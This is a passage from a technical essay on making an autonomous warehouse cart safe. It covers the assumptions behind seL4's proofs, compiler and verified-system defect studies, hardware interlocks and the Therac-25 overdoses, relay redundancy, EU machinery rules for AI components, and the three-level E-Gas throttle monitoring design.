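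The kernel also manages the processor's caches, which are small, fast memories that hold copies of recently used data. The proof leaves out the caches and assumes that the code managing them works. If that code fails, a program may read an outdated number, and the governor could use a distance measured before the worker stepped into the aisle.

The treatment of virtual memory, the hardware mechanism that keeps programs out of each other's memory, is also partly an assumption. The team proved the conditions under which the kernel's own use of memory is safe, but the prover cannot check whether any conditions are missing. The foundation tells readers that they "have to trust us" on this.

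Some devices write to memory without going through the processor, and the proof assumes that these are absent or behave correctly. The cart's camera might store each picture this way. If its driver gave it a wrong address, pixels could overwrite the governor's stopping distance, and the capabilities that restrain the planner would not stop the camera. A designer can prove the driver correct or add an IOMMU, hardware that limits the addresses a device can reach. But according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, none of the current proofs takes the IOMMU into account.

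The hardware has to work as the model predicts, within its operating conditions and without tampering. In *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics* (Heiser, 2026), Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, points out that software can sometimes cause hardware faults. He mentions Rowhammer, an attack in which a program accesses some memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change. A hostile planner might use Rowhammer to alter the governor's data without holding any capability for it.

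All these assumptions affect whether the governor works correctly. Another assumption, which matters only for confidentiality, is that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak. The foundation acknowledges that this is false, because the model leaves out timing. This matters to the designer of a surveillance drone that holds encryption keys, but the cart's designer can mostly ignore it because the proofs of functional correctness and integrity don't use the assumption.

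Finally, the prover could have a bug. The foundation considers this very unlikely for Isabelle/HOL, which relies on a small core of trusted code. It makes a somewhat weaker claim about two of the automatic tools that check the machine code. It advises anyone worried about the proof to consider the other assumptions first.

### Timing channels in 2026

Two programs can leak information to each other through the hardware they share. When program T uses part of the cache, it pushes out data that program S had there, and S then takes longer to read that data. S's read times can therefore reveal something about T's activity, although neither program can read the other's memory.

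The proposed remedy, time protection, gives each program its own part of the large caches outside the processor core. At every switch between programs, the kernel also clears the small caches and other stores inside the core, then waits until a fixed time before starting the next program. Sison explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that this worked in tests wherever the hardware supported it. The Arm and x86 processors in those tests had no instruction for clearing some of the internal stores, so the kernel could not close some channels. A research processor based on the open RISC-V design, developed with ETH Zürich, now has the missing features.

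The proof is unfinished. The kernel's own memory accesses also leave traces in the cache, so the team has to show that the kernel touches only addresses belonging to the right partition. In *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, Liang (2025) noted that no such proof existed and demonstrated a method on a small part of the kernel. In a June talk, *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, Sison (2026) laid out a route from the abstract specification through the refinement proof to the C code. Until the team completes the proof, engineers have to find and limit timing channels by measurement.

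### Which version has which proof

seL4 is verified only in particular versions on particular processors. The table combines *Verified Configurations* with later announcements in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*.

| Version | Completed proofs |
|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, on the Sabre Lite board | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality, machine code, system setup |
| 32-bit Arm, with support for virtual machines | Functional correctness |
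| 64-bit Arm | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality |
| 64-bit RISC-V, with time budgets (MCS) | Functional correctness |
| 64-bit x86 | Functional correctness, without the optimised path for common requests |
| Any version running on several cores | None |

On an older page, the seL4 project also claims the machine-code proof for 64-bit RISC-V. Buyers have reason to check whether the proof covers the exact release they use, because the seL4 Foundation's technical committee (2023) voted to allow releases on which nobody had run the machine-code check, provided they were marked as such.

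The version with time budgets, which lets a designer cap each program's use of the processor, would suit the cart best. The cart needs that cap, and it also needs the integrity proof to keep the planner out of the governor's memory. No version in the table has proofs of both the cap and integrity. Heiser expected the team to finish verifying the time-budget version in 2027.

### Four gaps between the proof and the cart

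The seL4 list covers only some of what can go wrong on a machine, because a kernel's specification doesn't describe floors or brakes. The cart's designers have to look for four kinds of error, and a method that finds one kind may miss the others.

Suppose the specification forbids the cart to drive into anyone in front of it but does not mention the rear. In a tight turn, the back corner swings outwards and pins a worker against a rack. The proved formula was true throughout, because the designers had only ruled out collisions at the front. Further proof of the same formula would not help, but a person who watched a cart turn might notice the omission.

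seL4 has a milder version of this problem. Its reference manual describes in English what each request to the kernel does, and programmers rely on those descriptions. Sison reports that nobody has yet proved that the formal specification matches them. The hardest cases are requests that make one program wait for another, as the cart's governor might wait for the scanner's next message. Any number of unrelated events can occur before the message arrives, and a proof has to show that none of them disturbs the waiting program. Sison found no published kernel verification that had attempted this, and described proofs for a few cases as almost complete.

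The second gap is a wrong model of the world, such as a braking rule proved for a dry floor and used on a wet one. Finding this error requires measuring how the brake performs on a wet floor, because reviewing the code cannot reveal it.

The third gap is unverified code around the proved part. Suppose the scanner reports distances in millimetres and its driver reads them as centimetres. A worker half a metre away then appears to be five metres away, and the governor, behaving as proved, permits full speed. Engineers can test the driver or prove it correct. Heiser argues that such proofs are becoming practical, since seL4 keeps components apart and lets engineers verify each one separately. One Ethernet driver for LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, has 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same device has 4,775.

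The hardware can also introduce errors. If the governor stores a gap of 1,310 millimetres and a cosmic ray flips a single bit, the stored number can become 5,406. No proof about the program can prevent the flip, so the usual defence is to add a second processor that checks its results against those of the first.

### Answers that arrive too late

A proof of functional correctness covers the result a program produces but does not limit how long the program takes. A governor that computed the right braking command after an hour could still be proved correct. A specification may require the brake command "before the cycle ends", but the end of the cycle is only an event in the program's sequence of steps, and the proof does not guarantee that it comes within a tenth of a second.

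The stopping formula requires a gap of 4.29 metres between a cart moving at 2 m/s and an approaching walker. This gap allows for 0.3 seconds before the brake takes hold. If a slow calculation makes the governor miss one decision, the delay rises to 0.4 seconds and the cart needs 4.88 metres, but the governor still enforces only 4.29.

Testing shows only the longest running time observed. The slowest case might occur only when the scanner reports an unusually large number of objects just after the planner has filled the cache with its own data, and tests may never produce this combination. The cache effect that leaks secrets can also slow the governor down, so designers have to allow for it even in a cart that holds no secrets.

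Worst-case execution-time analysis gives an upper limit on how long a program can take to run. Engineers start from the machine code and work out the largest number of times each loop can repeat. They assign every instruction the longest time the processor could take, including slow reads from memory, and find the path through the program with the highest total. The analysis may combine delays that cannot occur together, so the result is usually longer than any time seen in testing, but for a governor it is safer to overestimate.

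Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports verified limits of this kind for the kernel's machine code on an ARM11 processor. Such limits apply only to the type of processor analysed. According to Heiser, the analysis went out of date because Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take, and the team has recently redone it for open-source 64-bit RISC-V processors.

The cart's governor must also run on time. In Heiser's example, a control loop runs every 100 milliseconds and needs 20 milliseconds of processing. A network driver may interrupt it, but the kernel allows the driver only 2 microseconds in every 10. With no other interruptions, the control loop therefore finishes within about 25 milliseconds. This argument depends on an upper bound on the loop's processing time, another on the time the kernel's own operations take, and a kernel that enforces the driver's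 budget. If any of the three is missing, testing is the only evidence that the loop will meet its deadline.

### Defects found in compilers

Studies of real defects give some idea of how much these gaps matter. Compilers make a good comparison because CompCert has a correctness proof and many other compilers do the same job without one.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports three years of testing compilers with Csmith, the random program generator behind CompCert's clean result. Each program ends by printing a number calculated from its variables. The team compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the numbers. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. This method requires every test program to have only one correct meaning, so Csmith avoided the 191 kinds of operation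 whose behaviour the C standard leaves undefined.

The team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC miscompiled a test of whether 1 is greater than 255, so the result was true. Turning off optimisation, a common precaution in safety work, did not prevent 4 of the GCC bugs and 19 of the LLVM bugs.

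CompCert had bugs too, and their location is informative:

- Six bugs that silently produced wrong code were in the front end, which prepares the C program for translation and had no proof at the time.
- Two more came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected the resulting code.
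- Yang and colleagues also found a handful of crashes.

The team found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's proved optimisation stages, where the other compilers had many. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. The finding of no wrong-code bugs came from a later version.

The raw counts exaggerate the difference between the compilers. The team spent most of its effort testing GCC and LLVM because their developers fixed bugs quickly, and it moved on from the commercial compilers after finding a few bugs in each. Csmith generated no floating-point arithmetic, which a programmer might well use for the braking formula, so the study provides no evidence about how any of the compilers handle it.

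Ordinary compilers have since done better on this kind of test. John Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1. He found no errors in CompCert in either run; he found one in GCC in the first run, and none in GCC or Clang, LLVM's C compiler, in the second. But *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019) reports that developers were still fixing hundreds of bugs in GCC and LLVM each month.

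### Defects around proved systems

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three systems that already had proofs and that coordinate data across several computers: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. Most of the bugs were in the thin layer of unproved code that connected the protocols to the network and the disk, the others were in specifications and proof tools, and none were in the proved protocols.

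The seL4 project reports that its roughly 10,000 lines of verified code have had no functional correctness defects since it completed the first proof in 2009. Ordinary code of that size would have 10 to 30 bugs by the rule of thumb that Heiser uses, one to three per thousand lines. The project also reports small defects in every class of unproved code that the verified versions depend on. These are the developers' own figures, but anyone can inspect the code.

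In July 2026, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) announced a fix for a critical cache-management fault on 32-bit Arm that was present in all earlier versions. A program with the right capabilities could crash the whole system by asking the kernel to perform cache maintenance on a page that was no longer in use. This could happen on verified versions because the proof assumes that cache maintenance works. Four months earlier, Heiser had written that the verification rules out kernel crashes if its assumptions hold.

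On the cart, such a crash would stop both the governor and the planner. The brake would still engage if the motor drive depended on regular permissions from the governor. Many users were protected because the two standard toolkits for building systems on seL4 do not give programs the capabilities needed to cause the crash.

The same release fixed a fault similar to the one imagined earlier for the cart's assembly code. When the kernel switched between guest operating systems in virtual machines, one guest's value in a particular register could replace another's. The fault also affected verified Arm versions, but not ordinary programs running directly on seL4.

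Other faults were in versions without proofs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes a crash on x86 processors that had been possible since version 4.0.0. For version 17.0.0, the maintainers audited code that the proofs do not cover, including code in verified versions, and fixed more security problems, some of which Anthropic, an AI company, had reported.

Comparing the proved and unproved parts of one kernel has an advantage over comparing different products, because the same team wrote both parts to similar standards. But the unproved parts include the most awkward work, such as controlling caches and virtual machines, and some have had fewer users. The proof therefore probably accounts for much, but not necessarily all, of the difference in defects.

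### Whether proof only moves the errors

Almost every defect in these studies was in something the proof assumed or did not cover. Sceptics can therefore argue that proof moves errors into the assumptions, where fewer people look, instead of removing them.

The objection is right about where the remaining errors are. But the seL4 team corrected the 144 defects it found in its C code during verification, so those errors were removed rather than moved elsewhere. Most of the proof's assumptions also apply to an ordinary kernel, which needs working caches, correct startup code and a processor that follows its manual. An ordinary kernel also needs its own thousands of lines of code to be correct.

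The seL4 Foundation replies that a short, explicit list is much easier to examine than a whole program. The assembly and startup code total about 1,540 lines, roughly 15 percent of the size of the verified code. Fonseca and colleagues offer some support for this reply. They built a tool to test the boundaries between proved and unproved parts, and it could detect 13 of their 16 bugs.

A listed assumption can still be false. seL4's list included cache management, and the foundation describes the relevant code as thoroughly reviewed by hand, yet the crash remained in every version until July 2026. A list can also be incomplete. CompCert's developers left a limit out of their description of how a PowerPC processor behaves. The list for a cart is longer than the list for a kernel, and some of its entries, such as how fast people walk, vary between warehouses.

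The evidence is fairly strong for proved code and weak for whole machines. In two well-tested cases, a compiler and a kernel, errors of the kind the proof excludes have been absent or nearly so. Years of ordinary testing did not achieve this in comparable software. None of these studies measured accidents, and none compared a proved governor with an ordinary one that had received the same money and attention. For the cart, a proof of the braking code would justify spending less time testing that code and more on the scanner's driver, the wet floor and the wiring to the brake.

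## Hardware interlocks

The wiring to the cart's brake can stop the cart without running any program. Like other hardware interlocks, it removes something a dangerous action needs, such as current, pressure or room to move.

### Removing the means of harm

In IEC's rotating-blade example, a guard switch cuts the motor's power. In a good guard switch, opening the hinged cover pushes the contacts apart through rigid parts, which can separate them even if they have lightly welded together. If the blade takes several seconds to stop, the designer can add a lock that holds the cover shut until it does.

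An emergency-stop chain connects several red buttons in one circuit, and pressing any button breaks the circuit. The button stays down until somebody releases it, and releasing it does not restart the machine. The chain works only if a person notices the danger and reaches a button in time, so designers use it as a backup to other protection.

Some interlocks use no electricity. A steel block at the end of a robot arm's travel keeps the arm out of a walkway whatever the motor does, as long as the block can absorb the impact. In a hydraulic lift, a spring holds a relief valve shut against the oil pressure. If the valve's opening is one square centimetre and the spring pushes with 1,500 newtons, the valve opens at 150 bar and sends oil back to the tank. The pump can then run at full power without raising the pressure much further.

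### From the bumper to the brake

The cart has a foam bumper with a switch inside, in case the scanner misses somebody. Current flows from the battery through the emergency-stop buttons and the bumper switch to the coil of a relay. While the coil has current, it holds the relay's contacts closed, and those contacts supply both the brake and an enabling input on the motor drive. When the bumper touches a leg, four things happen:

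1. The bumper switch opens and the coil loses its current.
2. The relay's contacts spring open.
3. The drive loses its enabling signal and can no longer turn the motor.
4. The brake loses its current and its springs clamp the wheels.

In the circuit described above, a broken wire has the same effect as a pressed bumper, so if a forklift tears out the bumper's wire, the cart stops immediately. If the switch instead closed on contact to send a "stop" signal, the cart would keep running with the broken wire, and nobody would find the fault until the bumper hit someone and the cart failed to stop. Railway signalling relays follow the same principle as the cart's circuit.

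A short circuit is harder to deal with. If a crushed cable's two wires touch, current bypasses the switch and the bumper no longer works. Designers therefore often run a second circuit through a second set of contacts and compare the two.

The bumper also acts late. With a brake delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², a cart moving at 2 m/s travels 1.4 metres after touching someone. If the foam can compress by 15 centimetres, the cart can stop within that distance only if it is moving at about 0.47 m/s or less. At higher speeds, the worker still depends on the scanner and the governor.

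### Safe torque off

The enabling input on the cart's drive controls a function called safe torque off. A typical drive switches six transistors in sequence to turn the battery's direct current into three alternating currents, which create a rotating magnetic field that turns the motor. Safe torque off cuts power to the circuits that switch the transistors, so the drive's software cannot operate them even if it is still calculating a switching pattern.

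A transistor that fails by sticking on does not defeat this function, because the motor needs repeated switching to keep turning. Two stuck transistors can make some motors jerk through part of a turn, so the designer has to allow for that movement.

Safe torque off does not brake the motor or make its terminals safe to touch. A cart without a brake would coast on level ground and roll down a ramp. For machines that need a controlled stop, designers can have the drive slow the motor, then remove torque after a fixed delay. The timer must trigger torque removal even if the drive fails to respond to the slowdown command.

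### The Therac-25

The manufacturer of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine replaced many hardware interlocks with software. Leveson and Turner (1993) conclude in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that engineers adding computer control should keep the standard hardware interlocks.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) had built two earlier models, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, with the French company CGR. A computer made both more convenient to use, but both could work without it and kept their hardware interlocks. The Therac-20 also had independent circuits that monitored its electron beam. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and decided not to duplicate all of these interlocks and circuits. One programmer wrote its software over several years, reusing parts of the earlier programs.

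The machine treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. For electrons, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. For X-rays, a beam about 100 times stronger hit a metal target, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the X-rays it produced. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. Its third position held a mirror and a lamp for lining up the patient, and no beam was expected there. Firing the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position could kill the patient, and software checks had replaced many of the traditional interlocks meant to prevent this.

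AECL's March 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine left out programming errors and gave the event "computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ without justifying the figure. Eleven of the machines went into service, and Leveson and Turner document six massive overdoses. A normal single dose is about 200 rads.

| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose, rads | Outcome |
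|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Patient lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; patient died of cancer in November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Lower than at Yakima in 1987 | Chronic ulcer, later repaired by surgery |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Patient died of complications five months later |
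| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 25,000 when AECL reproduced the fault | Patient died three weeks later |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Patient, already terminally ill, died of complications in April |

After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a faulty switch on the turntable, although it could not reproduce the failure. It changed the switch arrangement and claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. A consultant to the clinic recommended a separate device to measure the turntable's position, and Canada's radiation regulator asked for one, but AECL did not install it at the time. When the hospital in Yakima reported a suspected overdose, AECL replied that the machine could not have caused it. The hospital's staff later said they had believed this partly because of the claimed safety improvement.

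The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients before its first accident. The operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor back up to change it to "e" for electron, and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The program was setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds, and it checked for edits only during the first part of that time, so it kept the beam settings for X-rays. Another part of the program read the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position, but no check compared the turntable position with the beam settings.

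The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed a dose far below the prescription, because the beam had overwhelmed the sensors that measured it. The operator, who was used to harmless stops, pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault after this accident. After the second accident, the clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator and found that the fault appeared only when she edited quickly.

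The fault behind the second Yakima accident was a counter that overflowed. The program added one to the counter on each pass through a setup routine, and another routine checked the turntable whenever the counter was not zero. The counter was one byte long and could hold numbers only up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the command to continue when the counter was at zero and the mirror was still in the beam's path.

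The Therac-20 contained the same editing fault that killed patients on the machine in Tyler, Texas. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever new students began using it. He traced the trips to the unusual ways students edited the settings. The independent circuits had stopped the beam each time, so the fault disrupted work but injured no one there.

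The two machines shared a programming error but had different hardware, so comparing them provides unusually direct evidence for interlocks. The interlocks also hid the error. Borger's machine had been tripping since the centre acquired it, and nobody had identified the cause. If AECL had investigated those trips as possible signs of a software error, it might have found the fault before the Therac-25 injured anyone.

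AECL first responded to the Tyler accidents by telling clinics to pull the cap off the cursor-up key and tape over its contacts. In February 1987, after the sixth accident, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) called for a hardware interlock on the turntable, and AECL told clinics to stop routine treatment. The final corrections included a turntable sensor and interlock, and an independent circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation. AECL also fixed the two known faults and made many other software changes. Ed Miller of the FDA wrote that the agency could not be certain anyone had found every dangerous software error, but was confident that the new protections would prevent another catastrophe.

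Both faults were coding errors that a proof against a suitable specification could have exposed. But Leveson and Turner call it misleading to blame only a software error, because AECL had also relied on one program for safety and failed to follow up reports of injuries. In *The Therac-25* (2017), Leveson adds that almost all software-related accidents involve flawed requirements rather than coding errors. She bases this on three decades of accident investigations but gives no count. If she is right, correct code alone would prevent few such accidents. An independent interlock can also help when the software's requirements are wrong, but only if the designer has identified the physical danger it must prevent.

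### Redundancy and self-testing

The relay in the bumper's circuit can also fail. If its contacts weld together, the brake and the drive keep their current when the bumper hits someone. Designers usually guard against this by putting the contacts of two relays in series, so that either relay can break the circuit.

A second relay helps much more if the machine tests both. Safety relays have an extra contact, rigidly linked to the main ones, that cannot close while a main contact is welded shut. If the cart's starting circuit runs through the extra contacts of both relays, a weld in either relay prevents the next start. The following figures assume that each relay welds once in 100 years on average and that the cart works for 20 years.

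| Arrangement | Chance of losing the protection in 20 years |
|---|---|
| One relay, untested | 18 percent |
| Two relays, untested | 3.3 percent |
| Two relays, tested daily | About 1 in 180,000 |
| Two relays, tested daily, with one weld in fifty affecting both | About 1 in 250 |

The last row shows the effect of common-cause failures. A single surge might weld both relays on the same day, and the test would find the damage too late. Once daily tests are in place, protecting the relays from surges or using two different relay designs improves safety more than adding a third identical relay.

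ISO 13849-1, the general standard for safety-related parts of machine controls, sorts such circuits into five categories.

| Category | Arrangement | Effect of one fault |
|---|---|---|
| B | Parts suited to the job | May disable the protection |
| 1 | Well-tried parts and principles | May disable the protection, but is less likely |
| 2 | One channel with regular tests | May disable the protection until a test finds the fault |
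| 3 | Normally two channels, with some faults detected | Does not disable the protection, but undetected faults may add up |
| 4 | Normally two channels, with thorough fault detection | Does not disable the protection, and neither does a build-up of faults |

Designers combine the category with estimates of how long each channel will run before a dangerous failure and what share of those failures the tests will detect. They also score their precautions against common-cause failures. These determine a performance level from a to e. Level d covers the same range of failure rates as SIL 2, and level e matches SIL 3.

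Counting components can be misleading, as the Therac-25 shows. After the Hamilton accident, AECL arranged the turntable's three position switches so that any one could fail without giving a false position. But one program still read all three switches, and in the Yakima accident it skipped the check. Two channels that feed the same unchecked program can fail together. To address this, some designers use a separate microcontroller to compare the channels, along with watchdog timers and paired processors.

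### Logic built into a chip

A relay circuit with ten switches has 1,024 combinations of switch positions, and an engineer can test all of them in an afternoon. Larger machines need more logic than relays can conveniently provide, so designers often use a programmable logic chip instead. They describe the circuit in a language that looks much like a programming language, and a tool turns the description into connections on the chip.

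Such a chip avoids some of software's problems, since it needs no operating system and no other program can take its processor time. But the description of its circuit can contain the same mistakes as a program, although people sometimes assume that hardware is free of them. An eight-bit counter on the chip returns to zero after 255, as the Therac-25's counter did, and a circuit that skips its check when the counter is at zero has the same fault.

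Chips with fixed circuitry can have design errors too. In 1994, users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong answers to some divisions because a table built into it lacked five entries. Replacing the chips cost Intel hundreds of millions of dollars.

A chip's practical advantage over software shrinks as the chip does more. Model checkers work well on small logic circuits, so a designer can often prove that an output stays off whenever a guard is open. A chip that also filters the scanner's readings and calculates stopping distances needs the same scrutiny as the governor's software. Nuclear engineers face the same choice between simple and complex protection on a larger scale, and Sizewell B in England has a simpler hard-wired system alongside its computerised one.

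### Limits of interlocks

An interlock responds to very few conditions. The bumper's circuit cannot distinguish a worker's leg from a cardboard box, and it will stop the cart even in a fire exit. A governor can adjust its limits to the situation, but only by relying on software and sensor readings.

Interlocks also wear out. Springs weaken, relief valves corrode shut, and foam bumpers harden. Many of these parts go months without acting, so the owner may learn of a failure only by testing them.

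People also defeat interlocks. A worker who has to clear a jam every few minutes may tape a spare magnet to a guard switch so that the machine keeps running with the guard open. In a survey published in 2006, the federation of German accident insurers, HVBG, estimated that people had bypassed about 37 percent of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or at times. The figure comes from questionnaires in one country and one industry, so it may not apply to warehouses today. Even so, a bypass rate near this would matter far more than the difference between two performance levels, because a bypassed interlock offers no protection, however reliable its parts are.

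Frequent false interventions encourage people to bypass interlocks. Operators could restart the Therac-25 with one key up to five times after a minor fault, and a therapist at one clinic reported days with about 40 such faults. After the Hamilton accident, Canada's regulator wanted some of these faults to require a full reset, but AECL only reduced the number of restarts from five to three. Manufacturers can make bypassing harder by using coded switches that a loose magnet will not operate. They can also remove the reason for it, for example by letting a technician run the machine slowly with the guard open while holding down an enabling switch.

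Removing power can be dangerous. A crane's electromagnet drops its load, and a drone falls. A robot arm may sag onto the person underneath unless its brakes engage when power is lost, as the cart's do. For such machines, an interlock can prevent particular actions, but the fallback controller needs power to bring the machine to a safe state.

### Rules for robots

ISO 10218:2025 is the main international standard for industrial robots. Its first part covers the robot, and its second covers the whole installation, including guards and tools. The previous edition, from 2011, set performance level d with a category 3 structure as the default for most safety-related controls, while the new edition specifies the performance required of individual safety functions. It also includes guidance, previously published separately, on limiting speed and contact force when people work close to a robot.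 The cart falls under ISO 3691-4, but ISO 10218 would also apply if a robot arm were mounted on it.

In the European Union, Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The regulation's original text gave the date as 14 January, and the machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions lists the correction. There is no transition period, according to *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Gowling WLG.

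The regulation requires an outside body to assess six categories of product. The European Parliament's summary lists two that concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and machinery with such systems built in. Gowling WLG explains that such machinery must stay within defined limits however its behaviour evolves. A governor or interlock that the learning system cannot alter is one way to enforce those limits.

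It is less clear whether "self-evolving" covers a neural network that stops learning before the machine leaves the factory. *Self Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, from the testing and certification company Intertek, argues that it may, if training has enabled the network to respond flexibly to new inputs. On that reading, a neural network that detects people and triggers the cart's brake would need outside assessment even if its software never changed. A bumper switch would not, which gives manufacturers a commercial reason to keep learned components out of the safety function.

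In July 2026, a separate law, Regulation 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI), removed machinery from the direct reach of the high-risk requirements in the EU's AI Act, which cover matters such as training data, documentation and human oversight. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, explains that the European Commission must write those requirements into the Machinery Regulation instead. They must apply from 2 August 2028, according to a British government memorandum in the Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026).

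These requirements apply only if two conditions are met. First, the AI must serve as a safety component, or its failure must be able to endanger people or property. Second, the machine must belong to a category subject to outside assessment, including categories whose makers may assess their own products if they follow recognised standards. The British government expects relatively few current machines to meet both conditions. The cart's maker might argue that its planner does not meet the first condition because the governor prevents the planner's mistakes from endangering anyone, but the maker would need good evidence that the governor does this.

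Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the gap before August 2028. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and does not brake, leaving no record of the cause. Manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but according to the article, standards cannot create protections missing from the law. The gap is narrower than this suggests, because the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements and compulsory assessments will apply from January 2027. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed a request from industry associations to delay the assessments of AI systems by at least 24 months.

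Humanoid robots fit these rules poorly. A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so safe torque off makes it collapse. If a robot 1.7 metres tall tips over like a rigid pole, its head hits the floor at about 7 m/s. Under the Machinery Regulation's general requirements, no moving part may fall when the power supply fails. A designer could give the robot two seconds to kneel before removing power, but its sensors, computer and joints would all have to work during that time. In 2025, ISO had no published standard specifically for robots that fall when they lose power. ISO 25785-1, which would cover industrial robots that balance actively, was still being drafted.

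## Separate safety microcontrollers

A bumper switch can stop the cart but cannot calculate a stopping distance, so the cart also needs a computer. Its builders could run the governor as a second program on the planner's computer or put it on a separate safety microcontroller. The microcontroller adds cost and more parts that can break, but it can handle faults that no extra program on the planner's computer can.

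### What the second computer adds

A damaged processor may miscalculate in every program it runs, including a program meant to detect the damage. AUTOSAR (2020), a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that standardises vehicle software, describes self-tests for a processor's arithmetic circuits, registers and memory access. These tests can find permanent damage but cannot reliably find a brief disturbance. A processor also cannot reliably report a fault in its own core, because the faulty core has to produce the report. A second processor can check the first one's results without relying on that core.

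The second computer also has its own memory. On a shared chip, a kernel such as seL4 can keep the planner out of the governor's memory, but it cannot repair a failed memory cell.

A separate clock matters because a computer measures time by counting the ticks of its own clock. If a fault makes the cart's only clock run at half speed, the governor decides every 0.2 seconds instead of every 0.1, but a timer driven by that clock also runs at half speed, so no decision appears late. The cart then needs the same longer gap as after a missed decision, but the governor does not enforce it. A microcontroller with its own clock would detect that messages were arriving at half the expected rate.

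A processor may start to miscalculate when its supply voltage sags, before it stops altogether. A small supervisor circuit therefore measures the voltage and holds the processor in reset whenever the voltage is outside a set range.

Finally, the microcontroller has its own shutdown path, a separate wire to the drive's safe torque off input. If the transistor that the main computer uses to switch the motor gets stuck on, no program on that computer can use it to turn the motor off, but the microcontroller's wire still works.

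### The three levels of E-Gas

In most modern cars, a computer rather than a cable links the accelerator pedal to the engine. The computer reads the pedal's position and uses an electric motor to move the throttle, the flap that lets air into a petrol engine. A wrong calculation could therefore make the car accelerate when the driver has not asked it to.

Carmakers have used a three-level design against this danger since the 1990s. Audi, BMW, Daimler, Porsche and Volkswagen compared their monitoring systems, found them very similar and agreed on a common version called E-Gas, after the German term for an electronic accelerator pedal. *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019), an engineer's commentary on the group's 17 guidelines, says that other companies may use it without worrying about patents.

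Level 1 runs the engine. It calculates how much torque, or turning force, the driver wants and sets the throttle and fuel to match. It also checks the sensors. In Bosch Motorsport's racing car systems, for example, the pedal and the throttle each have a second position measurement. *EGAS Architecture Concept*, a practitioner's guide, recommends giving paired sensors different response curves, separate wiring and separate power. If one pedal sensor always gives twice the voltage of the other, a short circuit between their wires makes the two voltages equal, so the computer can detect the fault.

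Level 2 checks level 1's result with a simpler calculation. It uses the pedal position and engine speed to work out the highest torque the driver could have meant, then compares this with an estimate of the torque the engine is producing. It can ignore fuel economy and smooth gear changes, so its program is much shorter than level 1's. It runs on the same processor as level 1, but in the layout AUTOSAR describes, it can read the raw sensor values instead of relying on level 1's processed ones.

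Level 3 includes a separate monitoring chip that repeatedly sends the main processor a number selecting a test calculation. The processor has to return the right result within a set time. The number varies because a frozen processor could otherwise keep sending its last correct result. The test uses the same kinds of instruction as level 2. After wrong or late results, the chip cuts power to the throttle motor and the fuel injectors through its own connections.

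### One fault through all three levels

Suppose a driver presses the pedal lightly, asking for 40 newton-metres of torque. A circuit in the processor's multiplier has just failed, so one bit of every result is stuck at 1. This adds 128 to any result in which that bit should be 0.

| Calculation | Correct result | Result with the stuck bit |
|---|---|---|
| Torque requested by level 1 | 40 | 168 |
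| Highest torque permitted by level 2 | 60 | 188 |
| Answer to the monitoring chip's question | 84 | 212 |

Level 1 opens the throttle for 168 newton-metres. Its sensor checks pass because the pedal sensors agree and the throttle has moved as commanded. Level 2 correctly estimates the engine's torque as 168, because the stuck bit is already 1 in that number. But it calculates the limit with the same multiplier, gets 188, and lets the engine continue.

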